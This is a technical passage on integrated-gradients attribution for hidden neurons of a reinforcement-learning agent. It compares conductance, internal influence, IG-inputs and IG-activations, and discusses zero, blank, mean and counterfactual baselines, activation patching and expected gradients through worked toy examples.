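Klas Leino and colleagues proposed an earlier score, internal influence, in 2018. It moves the observation in the same way as conductance but records only the neuron's average gradient:

Internal influenceᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂D/∂hᵢ dα

Internal influence leaves out how far the neuron's activation moved, so it can have the wrong sign for a contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues show this with a network that first computes f(x) = −x and then passes the result on unchanged. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to −1. The layer has only one unit, so that unit should get −1, as it does under conductance. Its internal influence is +1, because the output rises with the unit's activation, even though the activation fell here. They also found scores with incorrect signs in a real network that classified the sentiment of reviews.

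In a ReLU layer, the problem arises when a neuron is more active on the baseline observation than on the actual one. Suppose a neuron responds to solid ground and makes the agent more likely to wait, and the baseline observation shows solid ground where the actual one shows a gap. The neuron is inactive on the actual observation, which is one reason the agent jumps, so its contribution to jumping is positive even though its internal influence is negative.

 

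The size of internal influence is arbitrary too. If we double the scale of a ReLU neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights to keep the network's output the same, its internal influence halves. Its conductance stays the same, because the gradient at the neuron halves while the change in its activation along the path doubles.

IG-inputs fixes both problems by multiplying internal influence by the neuron's total change:

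IG-inputsᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂D/∂hᵢ dα

Here b is the layer's state on the baseline observation. Arora and colleagues trace this variant to *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, a 2024 paper by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, who seem to have arrived at it independently of conductance. The formula looks like the one for the joint layer path, but it takes the gradients along the curve that the layer follows as the observation moves. In the example, the gradients average 1/3 for y₁ and 1/2 for y₂, and both neurons change by 1. The scores are therefore 1/3 and 1/2. They add up to 5/6, so completeness fails.

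The missing 1/6 comes from y₂. Its gradient is largest near the end of the path, where y₂ also changes fastest, but IG-inputs averages the gradient as if y₂ changed at a constant rate. In general, a neuron's conductance minus its IG-inputs score is the covariance, along the path, between its gradient and its speed. The two scores match if the gradient or the speed is constant, and Arora and colleagues accept IG-inputs as a reasonable approximation when the neuron's steps are roughly equal.

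IG-inputs can violate completeness even when the layer has only one neuron. If that neuron is y = x² and the output is y², then the output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, and the whole change passes through y. IG-inputs attributes only 2/3 to y, and using more integration steps doesn't correct this.

In the appendix by Arora and colleagues, the integral for conductance writes the neuron's activation as a straight line from its baseline to its actual value. Taken literally, this makes the activation change at a constant rate and turns the formula into IG-inputs. The sum printed below the integral is correct, because it uses the neuron's actual change at each step.

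### IG-activations

IG-activations keeps the observation fixed and changes the activations directly. Arora and colleagues write it for one neuron at a time:

IG-activationsᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂D/∂hᵢ (h with neuron i at bᵢ + α(hᵢ − bᵢ)) dα

The other neurons of the layer stay at their actual values. Because only one variable moves, the integral is easy to evaluate:

IG-activationsᵢ = D(h) − D(h with neuron i at bᵢ)

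This equals the ablation score for replacing neuron i's activation with its baseline value. In the example, each neuron's gradient is 1 while the other neuron stays at 1, so each scores 1 and the scores sum to 2. The one-neuron version therefore has all the problems of ablation, including scores of zero for both neurons of an OR gate. It is also slower than ablation, because it uses ten gradient passes to approximate a number that one extra forward pass gives exactly.

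Probably no one has used the method this way on a large scale. Arora and colleagues attribute IG-activations to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which studied how language models choose between singular and plural verbs. The output was the difference between the two verbs' log probabilities, which equals their logit difference. The paper applied the method mostly to features, which are directions in activation space found by a separately trained network, but also to neurons.

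Marks and colleagues' formula moves a node, which can be a single number or a vector, from its value on a counterfactual sentence to its value on the actual one. They don't say outright whether a whole layer moves at once, but their description of the computation required suggests that it does. They write that the calculation can run in parallel for any number of nodes that don't depend on one another, and that the added computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. If each neuron moved separately, the computation would also grow with the number of neurons.

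Arora and colleagues built on the same code to study neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and report using ten backward passes for integrated gradients. That is far too few to move thousands of neurons one by one, so both papers probably moved whole layers, even though the later paper gives a formula for a single neuron.

In that case, IG-activations is the joint layer path with the activations from a counterfactual observation as the baseline. It satisfies completeness for the layer, apart from numerical error. But Marks and colleagues introduce it to approximate the effect of setting one node alone to its counterfactual value, and the joint path doesn't quite measure that. In the example, that effect has size 1 for each neuron, while the whole-layer version gives 1/2. The difference comes from the interaction between the neurons, so adding steps doesn't remove it.

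Anyone copying the formulas should also check three details:

- Marks and colleagues multiply by the counterfactual value minus the actual one, which reverses the sign. In their examples the output is also reversed, as the counterfactual verb's score minus the actual verb's, so a neuron that supports the correct verb still scores positive.
- Marks and colleagues sample the baseline end of each step, and Arora and colleagues sample the other end. On the joint layer path of the example, ten steps give each neuron 0.45 by the first rule and 0.55 by the second.
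- The appendix by Arora and colleagues leaves out the division by the number of steps for both IG-inputs and IG-activations. Their main text includes it for IG-activations.

The table sets the variants side by side for a layer of N neurons and a path of m steps.

| Variant | What moves | What stays fixed | Completeness | Cost | Scores for y₁ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint layer path | All neurons of the layer, in a straight line | The observation | Yes | m passes through the policy head | 1/2 and 1/2 |
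| Conductance | The observation, and the layer with it | Only the weights | Yes | m passes through the network | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| IG-inputs | The observation, and the layer with it | Only the weights | No | m passes through the network | 1/3 and 1/2 |
| IG-activations, one neuron at a time | One neuron | The observation and the layer's other neurons | No | m × N passes through the policy head | 1 and 1 |

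### When the variants agree

All four variants give the same scores if the policy head is linear and they use the same two end states. Each gradient is then a constant weight wᵢ, so every variant gives wᵢ(hᵢ − bᵢ), whatever the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues treat this result as a sanity check on conductance. The linear case covers the last hidden layer of many agents.

In earlier layers, the variants can agree for two other reasons. The first is that the layer is an affine function of the observation (a linear function plus a constant). A straight path of observations then produces a straight path of activations at a constant speed, so the joint layer path, conductance and IG-inputs give the same attributions. The one-neuron version can still differ. If y₂ were x instead of x², it would still give 1 to each neuron, while the other three would give 1/2 to each.

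A ReLU layer behaves like an affine function between two observations if no ReLU up to and including that layer switches on or off on the path between them. This is plausible for two nearly identical frames, but much less so for a blank frame and a busy one.

The second reason is that the neurons don't interact, so the logit difference is a sum of separate functions, one for each neuron. The joint layer path, conductance and the one-neuron version then all give each neuron the change in its own function. IG-inputs can still be wrong, as in the example with a single neuron.

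### Choosing a variant for an agent

Conductance suits questions about a change in what the agent observes, such as which neurons carried the effect of a wider gap to the decision to jump. It works best when the intermediate observations are situations the agent could encounter, as they are for a distance or speed reading. Conductance requires a baseline observation. It is undefined if the baseline is a layer state that no observation produces, such as the average activation of each neuron, because there is no path of observations to follow.

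The joint layer path suits questions about the policy head, such as how changing the layer's state from b to h affected the preference for jumping. Its scores depend only on those two states and the policy head, while conductance also depends on the earlier layers. If y₂ were x instead of x², the end states and the policy head would be the same, but the conductances would change from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/2 and 1/2. Arora and colleagues consider conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply integrated gradients to hidden units. That seems right if the question begins with the observation, but the dependence on earlier layers is a distraction if the question is about the policy head.

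The best way to find out what would happen if one neuron went back to its baseline value is to ablate it. If there are too many neurons for that, Nanda's blog post *Attribution Patching* describes an approximation that needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them. The approximation multiplies each neuron's change by its gradient at a single point, so it can miss saturated neurons. IG-inputs is not obviously the right method for any particular question. It needs the same passes as conductance, so the main reason to use it is to compare results with papers that used it.

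The number of passes can matter when the analyst wants scores for many layers. Conductance needs only one set of passes for the whole network, because every layer uses the same path of observations and each backward pass reaches all the layers. The joint layer path needs a new set for each layer. With 50 steps and ten layers, conductance takes 50 passes and the joint layer path takes 500, although its passes for later layers are shorter.

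Skip connections that bypass the layer also affect the choice. With the joint layer path, the analyst can hold them fixed, and the neurons' scores then add up to the change that the layer alone causes. Conductance lets them change along with the observation, so part of the total change flows around the layer. The scores then add up to the total only if the analyst also scores the bypass as an extra unit.

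## Fixed baselines: zero, blank observation and average activation

The baseline defines what it means for a neuron to contribute nothing. For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image to represent the absence of objects. It is less clear what absence means for a hidden neuron. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline has to be a value the variable could take, so a baseline meant to represent a missing activation can't be distinguished from a real activation with the same value.

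The jump and wait example shows how much depends on this choice. The logits were F(jump) = h₁h₂ and F(wait) = h₂, the activations were (2, 1), and a baseline of (0, 0) gave neuron 1 an attribution of 1 and neuron 2 an attribution of 0. Now suppose neuron 1 idles at 1 when nothing is happening, and the analyst uses (1, 0) as the baseline. Both logits are still 0 there, so the total to divide is still 1. On the new path, h₁ = 1 + α and h₂ = α:

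- Neuron 1 has gradient h₂ = α, which averages 1/2. It moves by 1, so its attribution is 0.5.
- Neuron 2 has gradient h₁ − 1 = α, which also averages 1/2. It moves by 1, so its attribution is 0.5.

Neuron 2 now gets half the credit because the path no longer passes through states where h₁ is below 1. In those states, raising h₂ favours waiting, which had cancelled its contribution to jumping later in the path.

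Both pairs of scores are correct, but one is for the change from a silent layer and the other is for the change from an idling one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as a possible advantage of explicit baselines, because choosing a baseline specifies which question is being asked. The simplest option is to use one fixed baseline for every observation, usually zero, the layer's activations on a blank observation, or its average activations over recorded play.

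### All activations at zero

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients show how the layer's activity as a whole produced the preference for an action. Zero is a natural baseline for a ReLU layer because a neuron that outputs zero is off and adds nothing to the next layer's sums.

Some ablation experiments support using zero as the baseline. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) removed more and more units from convolutional networks trained to classify small photographs, and found that setting the units to zero did much less damage than setting them to their means. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) ablated neurons in reward models, which score the answers of language models, and found that the results varied less with zero than with the mean. Both findings suggest that these networks keep working fairly normally when some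 of their neurons output zero, though this doesn't prove that zero means absence.

Zero has no such special meaning in many other layers. A tanh neuron, for example, ranges from −1 to 1, so zero is just the midpoint. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation on language models but concedes there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for their components. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that zero can be so unusual for an intermediate node that it sends a strong signal itself.

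This can happen in a ReLU layer too. A neuron that stays between 4 and 6 throughout play is never near zero. Even if every neuron is often off, they may never all be off at once, so the network may never produce the zero vector. If so, the path starts in a region where the training data do not constrain the gradients, as Sarpong and Commey note.

*Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raises a further objection that is specific to agents. A straight line from the zero vector doesn't reflect how features change from one time step to the next during an episode.

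### A blank observation

The analyst can get a baseline from a blank observation by feeding the network something like a black frame and recording the layer's activations. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) describes this method for image classifiers, with a straight line from the baseline image's activations to those of the actual image.

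Scores against the blank-observation baseline show which neurons carried the effect of what is on the screen. Activity that comes only from the network's biases is present on the blank observation too, so it drops out of the scores. The baseline is also a state the network can produce, at least when given a black frame. With this baseline, an analyst can compare conductance with the joint layer path using the same two end states.

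The weakness of a blank frame is that it may still carry information for the agent. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game. The game shows the agent's velocity in two small squares in the top left corner of each frame. Black in the left square means moving left at full speed, and black in the right square means falling at full speed. An all-black frame therefore shows a character doing both. A better blank would probably make the two squares mid-grey, for no movement, and black out the rest.

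Sensor readings have the same problem. A distance of zero to the nearest wall means a collision, not a missing reading. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A level of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor way to represent an unknown level. An analyst should therefore choose the blank value for each input separately.

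Black frames can also be too unfamiliar to give typical activations. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh et al., 2020) describes black images and uniform random noise as statistical outliers for most pretrained classifiers. Researchers still use black frames with agents. *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* (2024) used an all-black baseline to attribute each dimension of an agent's internal representation to camera pixels, then weighted these scores by how much each dimension contributed to the policy's output.

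### The average over recorded play

To compute the average-activation baseline, the analyst records the layer's activations over many frames of play and averages them for each neuron. The scores then show which neurons make this moment different from a typical one. *Circuit Breaking* argues that the mean represents missing information better than zero does, because it is the best general estimate of a neuron's value when that value is unknown.

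*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its mean deletes the information that varies across the data and keeps whatever is constant. So with a mean baseline, a neuron whose activation is 5 in every frame gets an attribution of zero, even if the agent couldn't play without it. With a zero baseline, the same neuron might have the largest attribution in the layer. The mean is therefore better for explaining why the agent jumped here and not elsewhere, but poor for finding everything the policy relies on.

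The average depends on which frames are included. If the agent spends 90% of its time running over flat ground, the baseline will be close to the running state, and a recording with more enemies would give different scores. In a convolutional layer, which repeats the same detectors at every position on the screen, the analyst also has to decide whether to average each position separately. The CoinRun agent always appears in the centre of the frame, so separate averages keep the activation caused by the agent at the centre of the baseline, while a single average for the whole screen spreads it over every position.

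The biggest problem is that the average state may never occur. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey image. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 in nine frames out of ten and 2 in the tenth has a mean of 0.2, a value it never takes. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using a neuron's most common value instead, which is zero in this example.

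Averaging can cause a worse problem when the logits depend on combinations of neurons. Suppose that in every frame one of two neurons is at 1 and the other is at 0, and each is at 1 half the time. Their average is (0.5, 0.5). If the logit difference is min(a₁, a₂), it is 0 in every real frame but 0.5 at the baseline. In a frame with activations (1, 0), integrated gradients attributes −0.5 to the second neuron for removing a preference that existed only at the baseline.

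Analysts could also search for a good constant instead of averaging. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) does this for language models, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes the chosen constant as the one that minimizes the model's loss. The equivalent for an agent would be the constant that disturbs its play least. Like the average, this constant may not match any state that occurs in play.

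### Neurons that sit at their baseline

With all three baselines, a neuron whose activation equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, however much the action logit depends on it, because the formula multiplies the neuron's average gradient by hᵢ − bᵢ. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes that this distance factor gives more weight to values far from the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that integrated gradients with a black baseline never highlights an image's black pixels, even when they belong to the object that the classifier recognized.

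Silent neurons matter in agents too. *Not Just a Black Box* notes that a ReLU that doesn't fire can still carry information. Consider a neuron g that is 1 over solid ground and 0 over a gap, with this policy head:

F(jump) = 1

F(wait) = 2g

The logit difference is 1 − 2g, so the agent favors jumping when there is a gap and waiting on solid ground. If 90% of the recorded frames show solid ground, the neuron's mean activation is 0.9. The table gives the neuron's attribution under each baseline.

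| Observation | Logit difference | Attribution from zero | Attribution from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (g = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Solid ground (g = 1) | −1 | −2 | −0.2 |

Over the gap, the agent jumps because this neuron is inactive, but the zero baseline gives the neuron a score of zero, while the mean baseline gives it a large score. On solid ground, the neuron is the only reason the agent waits, but the mean baseline gives it only −0.2. A blank-observation baseline would probably behave like the zero baseline, because a black frame shows no ground.

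*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reports a similar result for a network that models the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations whose state circles around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all the variables showed little importance near the centre.

A baseline is meant to represent the absence of a feature, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that we wouldn't want the method to highlight missing features. However, a feature can be at its baseline value without being missing, and it still gets a score of zero. Every fixed baseline has this problem at some value, which is one reason to use baselines taken from other observations. A simple precaution is to record each neuron's average gradient along with its score. If the score is near zero but the gradient isn't, the neuron may look unimportant only because its activation is close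 to the baseline.

### Relabelling a neuron

Another objection to the zero baseline is that zero can depend on how the network happens to represent a quantity. In the jump and wait example, replace h₁ with g₁ = h₁ − 1 and let the next layer add the 1 back:

F(jump) = (g₁ + 1)h₂

F(wait) = h₂

Relabelling leaves the agent's logits, and so its policy, unchanged on every observation. The actual activations are now (1, 1) and the logit difference is g₁h₂. With a zero baseline, each neuron gets 0.5, whereas before the relabelling they got 1 and 0. The attributions change because g₁ = 0 is the same state as h₁ = 1, so the zero baseline of the new network is the (1, 0) baseline of the old one. This doesn't break implementation invariance, because that axiom compares policy heads that receive the same activations. But an analyst who always uses zero would get two different explanations of the same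 behaviour.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this kind of test on a network's inputs. They trained a small ReLU network to recognize handwritten digits from pixels between 0 and 1. They then shifted the pixels to between −1 and 0 and made a second network with the same weights but first-layer biases that cancelled the shift. The two networks had identical activations from the first layer onwards, so they made identical predictions.

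Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different heatmaps for the two networks. A black image as the baseline gave identical heatmaps, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifted from 0 to −1 along with all the other pixel values.

The black baseline, like the zero baseline, failed when the shift differed from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint checkerboard to every image, again with biases that cancelled it, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. They repeated this with a hand-drawn cat, and the cat was visible in the explanation for a digit.

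In the formula, the gradients are the same in both networks, so a baseline passes if h − b is also the same, which happens whenever the baseline shifts along with the activations. Mean activations always shift this way. If neuron 1 averages 1.2 before the relabelling, it averages 0.2 afterwards, and its distance from the mean doesn't change. The activations on a blank observation also shift, provided the analyst uses the same observation for both networks. So for hidden neurons, the shift argument counts against zero but not against the other two baselines.

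Defenders of zero can reply that the ReLU function itself fixes zero as a neuron's output when it is off, whereas whoever prepares the data chooses whether pixels run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. The relabelled neuron g₁ would be −1 when h₁ is off, and no ReLU neuron can output −1. Changes that keep a ReLU layer intact, such as reordering or rescaling its neurons, leave zero where it is.

This reply works only for neurons that switch off during play. Suppose h₁ is at least 1 on every observation. Lowering its bias by 1 turns it into g₁, which is also an ordinary ReLU neuron, and the next layer can compensate as before. The agent behaves the same with either version, but the zero-baseline scores differ. Counting how often each neuron is off in recorded play is therefore a useful check before relying on a zero baseline.

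### What the policy head prefers at the baseline

The attributions add up to D(h) − D(b), so they leave out any preference that the policy head already has at the baseline. In the ground and gap example, the logits at the zero baseline are 1 for jumping and 0 for waiting. Over a gap the neuron's activation is also zero, so the attributions add up to 0 and explain none of the preference for jumping.

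This is easy to detect by computing the logits at the baseline first. *WOMBAT* (2026), which tests attribution methods on 14 networks that look for patterns in molecules, reports such a check. All 14 predict that there is no pattern when every input feature is zero.

Checking the baseline logits once may not be enough if the policy head has other inputs, such as memory from earlier time steps. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) measured a text model's output at several baselines and found that it varied with text length. With the mean and padding-token baselines, the output peaked for short texts and settled at a high value for long ones. This was partly why the paper preferred the zero baseline. For an agent with memory, the analyst should similarly recompute the baseline logits at each time step.

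Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the output itself. Their output was a probability, and a near-zero probability of "elephant" has a clear meaning. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives a reason why an input of zero often works as a baseline. If a network has no biases and its nonlinearities all pass through the origin, a zero input produces an output of exactly zero for every class. With biases, the output is often still near zero.

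A logit near zero has no special meaning, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. Using action probabilities instead doesn't help much, because they sum to 1 and so can't all be near zero. At a baseline where the probability of jumping is near zero, for example, the agent almost always takes some other action.

The logit difference has a meaningful zero, the point where the two actions are equally likely. With more than two actions, the corresponding point is where all the logits are equal. *FRInGe* (2026) discusses the argument that "no information" should mean maximum entropy in the model's output, which occurs when every option has the same probability.

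Equal probabilities aren't always neutral, though, because the behavior they produce depends on how the designers listed the actions. The CoinRun agent has nine actions, three of which do nothing, so choosing evenly among all nine leaves it idle a third of the time. If the designers had merged the three idle actions into one, choosing evenly would leave it idle a seventh of the time.

An analyst could also judge a baseline by the agent's usual behavior. If the agent runs right in most frames, the analyst may want to treat running right as the default and explain only departures from it. Hilton and colleagues applied a similar standard to their agent's value function. They judged zero a good baseline because the value function's output at zero was of the same order of magnitude as its average.

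Baselines with the same neutral output can give different attributions, so checking the output isn't enough to choose between them. In the jump and wait example, both logits are 0 at every baseline of the form (c, 0). The attributions from such a baseline are 1 − c/2 for neuron 1 and c/2 for neuron 2. As c increases from 0 to 2, all the credit moves from neuron 1 to neuron 2.

Using an optimizer to find a neutral state would be risky for a similar reason. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope could produce a baseline with a score of zero for "elephant", and the attributions could then reflect quirks of that picture. They therefore want the baseline to carry no signal, as well as have a score of zero. If a baseline suits the question but the policy head isn't neutral there, keeping that baseline and reporting D(b) as a separate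 default preference seems better than searching for a state where D is zero.

### How much the choice changes the scores

The choice of baseline can have a large effect for image classifiers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet pictures and measured heatmap quality with DiffID, where higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture. Goh and colleagues also got better results on their perturbation test with a noise baseline than with a black one, though the difference was smaller.

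Those experiments attributed outputs to pixels. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) is closer to the case of hidden neurons, because it applied integrated gradients to the hidden layers of three classifiers. It used the scores to measure how much a visual concept, such as stripes, contributed to the logit of a class, such as zebra. Replacing the zero baseline with the mean hardly changed the ranking of the images, with average rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Even a random noise baseline gave correlations of about 0.97 to 0.98.

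This is reassuring, but ranking images is an easier test than ranking neurons. In a linear policy head, neuron i's score is wᵢ(hᵢ − bᵢ). Changing the baseline adds the same constant to that neuron's score on every observation, which can't change the order of the observations but can change the order of the neurons. If two neurons both have a weight of 1 and activations of 5 and 1, a zero baseline gives them scores of 5 and 1. If their mean activations are 4.8 and 0, the mean baseline gives them scores of 0.2 and 1, so the second neuron ranks first. The results from *Visual-TCAV* therefore don't show that a list of an agent's most important neurons would stay the same under a different baseline.

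An analyst can test this by rerunning the joint layer path from a second baseline. If a neuron ranks high from both zero and the mean, its importance doesn't depend on which of the two is used. If its score changes sign, the analyst has to name the baseline in any claim about which action the neuron supported. Goh and colleagues suspect that a single baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data "may not exist".

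## Baselines taken from other observations

An analyst can take the baseline from another observation chosen to fit the question, rather than look for one baseline that suits every observation. For example, if the agent jumps at an enemy, the analyst can remove the enemy from the frame, run the network again and use the layer's new activations as the baseline. The edited frame is a counterfactual observation because it differs from the original in one chosen respect. The attributions then add up to the difference in the jump logit between the two frames, so they show which neurons make the agent act differently when the enemy is there.

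### Two contrasts, two rankings

In the jump and wait example, suppose h₁ is the character's speed, and h₂ is 1 if an enemy is in view and 0 if not. The logit difference, h₁h₂ − h₂, equals (h₁ − 1)h₂. With an enemy in view, the jump logit is higher than the wait logit at speeds above 1 and lower at speeds below 1, as it might be if the character needed a run-up to clear the enemy. Without an enemy, the two logits are equal. In the frame under study, the speed is 2 and an enemy is in view, so the activations are (2, 1) and the logit difference is 1.

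One counterfactual frame shows the same enemy with the character standing still, which gives a baseline of (0, 1) and a logit difference of −1. Only h₁ changes between the two frames, rising by 2. Its gradient is h₂ = 1 along the whole path, so neuron 1 gets an attribution of 2 and neuron 2 gets 0.

Another counterfactual is the same speed with no enemy, (2, 0), where the logit difference is 0. Now only h₂ changes, rising by 1. Its gradient is h₁ − 1 = 1, so neuron 1 gets an attribution of 0 and neuron 2 gets 1.

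| Baseline | Question | Total change | Neuron 1 (speed) | Neuron 2 (enemy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Why does the agent jump at this enemy, when it would wait if it were standing still? | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | Why does the agent prefer jumping here, when it would have no preference without the enemy? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ranking of the neurons reverses under the other baseline, and both rankings are correct. The question "Why did the agent jump?" is incomplete until the analyst specifies what the jump is being compared with.

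A neuron with the same activation in both frames always gets a score of zero. This is the purpose of taking the baseline from another observation, though it is a nuisance with a fixed baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes the same point about medical data, proving that with a perfect counterfactual baseline, integrated gradients gives nonzero scores only to the inputs that the disease changed. It also shows that the bound on the error in the scores tightens as an imperfect counterfactual gets closer to the perfect one.

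That second result is less reassuring for networks with kinks. For the AND gate min(a₁, a₂) with both activations at 1, changing the baseline from (0, 0.01) to (0.01, 0) moves all the credit from a₁ to a₂.

### What a contrast leaves out

In *how to think about activation patching*, Neel Nanda describes a model as a large collection of circuits, many of which are in use on any given input. A well-matched pair of observations keeps most of these circuits the same, so they drop out of the comparison. This makes the list of important neurons shorter and more specific, but it also leaves out neurons the behaviour needs. With the baseline (2, 0), for example, the speed neuron scores 0, although the agent would have waited if its speed had been 0.

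Redundancy causes a similar omission. Suppose the agent faces both a gap and an enemy in the OR gate, min(a₁ + a₂, 1), where either is enough to make it jump. If the counterfactual removes only the enemy, the logit difference stays at 1 and both neurons score 0. These scores are correct if the question is whether the enemy made a difference, since the gap was enough by itself. To find the neurons behind the jump, the analyst needs a counterfactual that also removes the gap, which gives each neuron a score of 1/2.

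Contrasts help with silent neurons. In the previous section, a neuron that fired over solid ground was off over a gap, so a zero baseline gave it no credit for the jump. If the baseline is the same frame with the gap filled in, the neuron goes from 1 to 0 and the logit difference goes from −1 to 1, so its attribution is 2, the full change in the logit difference. Swapping the two frames changes the attribution to −2. On the joint layer path, swapping always flips the sign, because the gradients along the line are the same in both directions and only the sign of the neuron's change is reversed.

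Matched pairs can be hard to find. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that three common gradient methods for language models need an aligned counterpart of the input. Marks and colleagues use a zero baseline when they have no pair, and Arora and colleagues also test one, because for many behaviours nobody knows in advance which two inputs to contrast.

An analyst who controls the agent's simulator can often load the same game state and delete one object. Other edits are harder to isolate. The CoinRun character stays centred, so moving it one step shifts everything else on the screen and probably changes the activations of most neurons in the layer. If the agent has memory, the analyst must also choose whether the baseline represents an enemy that was never there or one that has just vanished. Deleting the enemy from only the latest frame produces the second case, which may never occur in play.

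### Activation patching

Contrastive baselines are closely related to activation patching, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for activation patching.

Copying the whole layer from the counterfactual run changes the logit difference from D(h) to D(b), if nothing bypasses the layer. Integrated gradients with a counterfactual baseline divides exactly this change among the neurons. *EAP-GP* (2025), a paper on finding the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, uses "baseline input" and "counterfactual input" interchangeably.

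When the analyst patches one neuron at a time, the result depends on which run receives the copy. Take a counterfactual with no speed and no enemy, (0, 0):

- Copying from the counterfactual run into the actual one lowers the logit difference by 2 for the speed neuron and by 1 for the enemy neuron.
- Copying from the actual run into the counterfactual one changes it by 0 for the speed neuron, because there is no enemy to jump over, and by −1 for the enemy neuron, because a stationary agent waits for an enemy.

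The averages of the two effects are 1 and 0, which are also the integrated gradients scores. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* works through a similar example with the function a + b − ab. Patching into the actual run counts the product twice, patching into the baseline run never counts it, and integrated gradients counts it once. With more than two neurons, the matching average is the Shapley value. Integrated gradients always equals the Shapley value if the output is linear in each neuron when the others are held fixed, but the two can differ otherwise.

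Patching every neuron separately takes many passes, so researchers often use the one-gradient approximation from *Attribution Patching*:

Estimated effectᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂D/∂hᵢ (h)

This is the formula for integrated gradients, but with the gradient at the actual activations instead of the average gradient along the path. Unlike integrated gradients, it can change in size when the two observations swap places, because the gradient is then taken at the other observation's activations.

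The approximation fails completely for KL divergence, a common measure of how far a patch moves the whole output distribution. Before any patch, the two distributions being compared are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient there is also zero, so every component gets an estimated effect of zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) avoids this by adding up gradients along the path between the two inputs. An analyst who measured an agent's action probabilities with KL divergence would have the same problem and could use the same remedy.

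The approximation can be poor for other outputs too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared it with real patching on the connections between a model's components and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make it miss important components. They recommend using it first to choose which components to test with real patching.

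### Averaging over many observations

If there is no natural counterfactual, the analyst can compute the scores against many recorded observations and average them. Erion and colleagues call this expected gradients. Each sample needs only one gradient, because the program draws a random baseline b and a random point α on its path at the same time:

EGᵢ = average over b and α of (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂D/∂hᵢ (b + α(h − b))

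The scores add up to D(h) minus the average of D over the baselines. For baselines from recorded play, this total measures how much more the agent prefers jumping here than on average.

The average of D can differ a lot from D at the average activations. In an earlier example, one of two neurons was at 1 and the other at 0 in every frame, and the logit difference D was min(a₁, a₂). D was therefore 0 in every frame but 0.5 at the mean state (0.5, 0.5). With expected gradients, the average of D over the baselines is 0, so the scores for the frame (1, 0) correctly add up to 0.

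The individual scores are still not zero. Half the baselines are (1, 0) itself and give scores of (0, 0). The other half are (0, 1). Both (0, 1) and (1, 0) come from real observations, but the straight line between them passes through states that don't, such as (0.5, 0.5), and this gives scores of (0.5, −0.5). The averages are 0.25 and −0.25.

Averaging also reduces the problem of neurons whose activation equals the baseline, since a neuron rarely has the same activation in every frame. But it doesn't help if the policy head is linear, because the average score is then the neuron's weight wᵢ times its activation minus its mean. Expected gradients therefore gives exactly the same scores as the mean baseline in the last hidden layer of many agents, and a neuron at its mean still gets zero.

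The average can hide differences between contrasts. Averaged over the two baselines in the table above, the speed neuron scores 1 and the enemy neuron scores 0.5. A reader might conclude that both neurons contributed to one effect, although each contrast involves only one of them. If a neuron scores 2 against half the baselines and −2 against the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a neuron that does nothing. Reporting the spread of the scores along with the average reveals such cases.

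Narrowing the set of baselines makes the question more specific. *FRInGe* cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than using a zero baseline. For an agent, the equivalent would be frames that resemble the input except for the feature under study, such as frames at a similar speed with no enemy in view.

The baselines can also be random noise, but noise centred on the actual activations reveals little about why the agent prefers one action. With a linear policy head, every neuron's average score is exactly zero because the baselines average out to the actual activations. With other policy heads, the average scores add up to the difference between D(h) and the average of D in the surrounding region.

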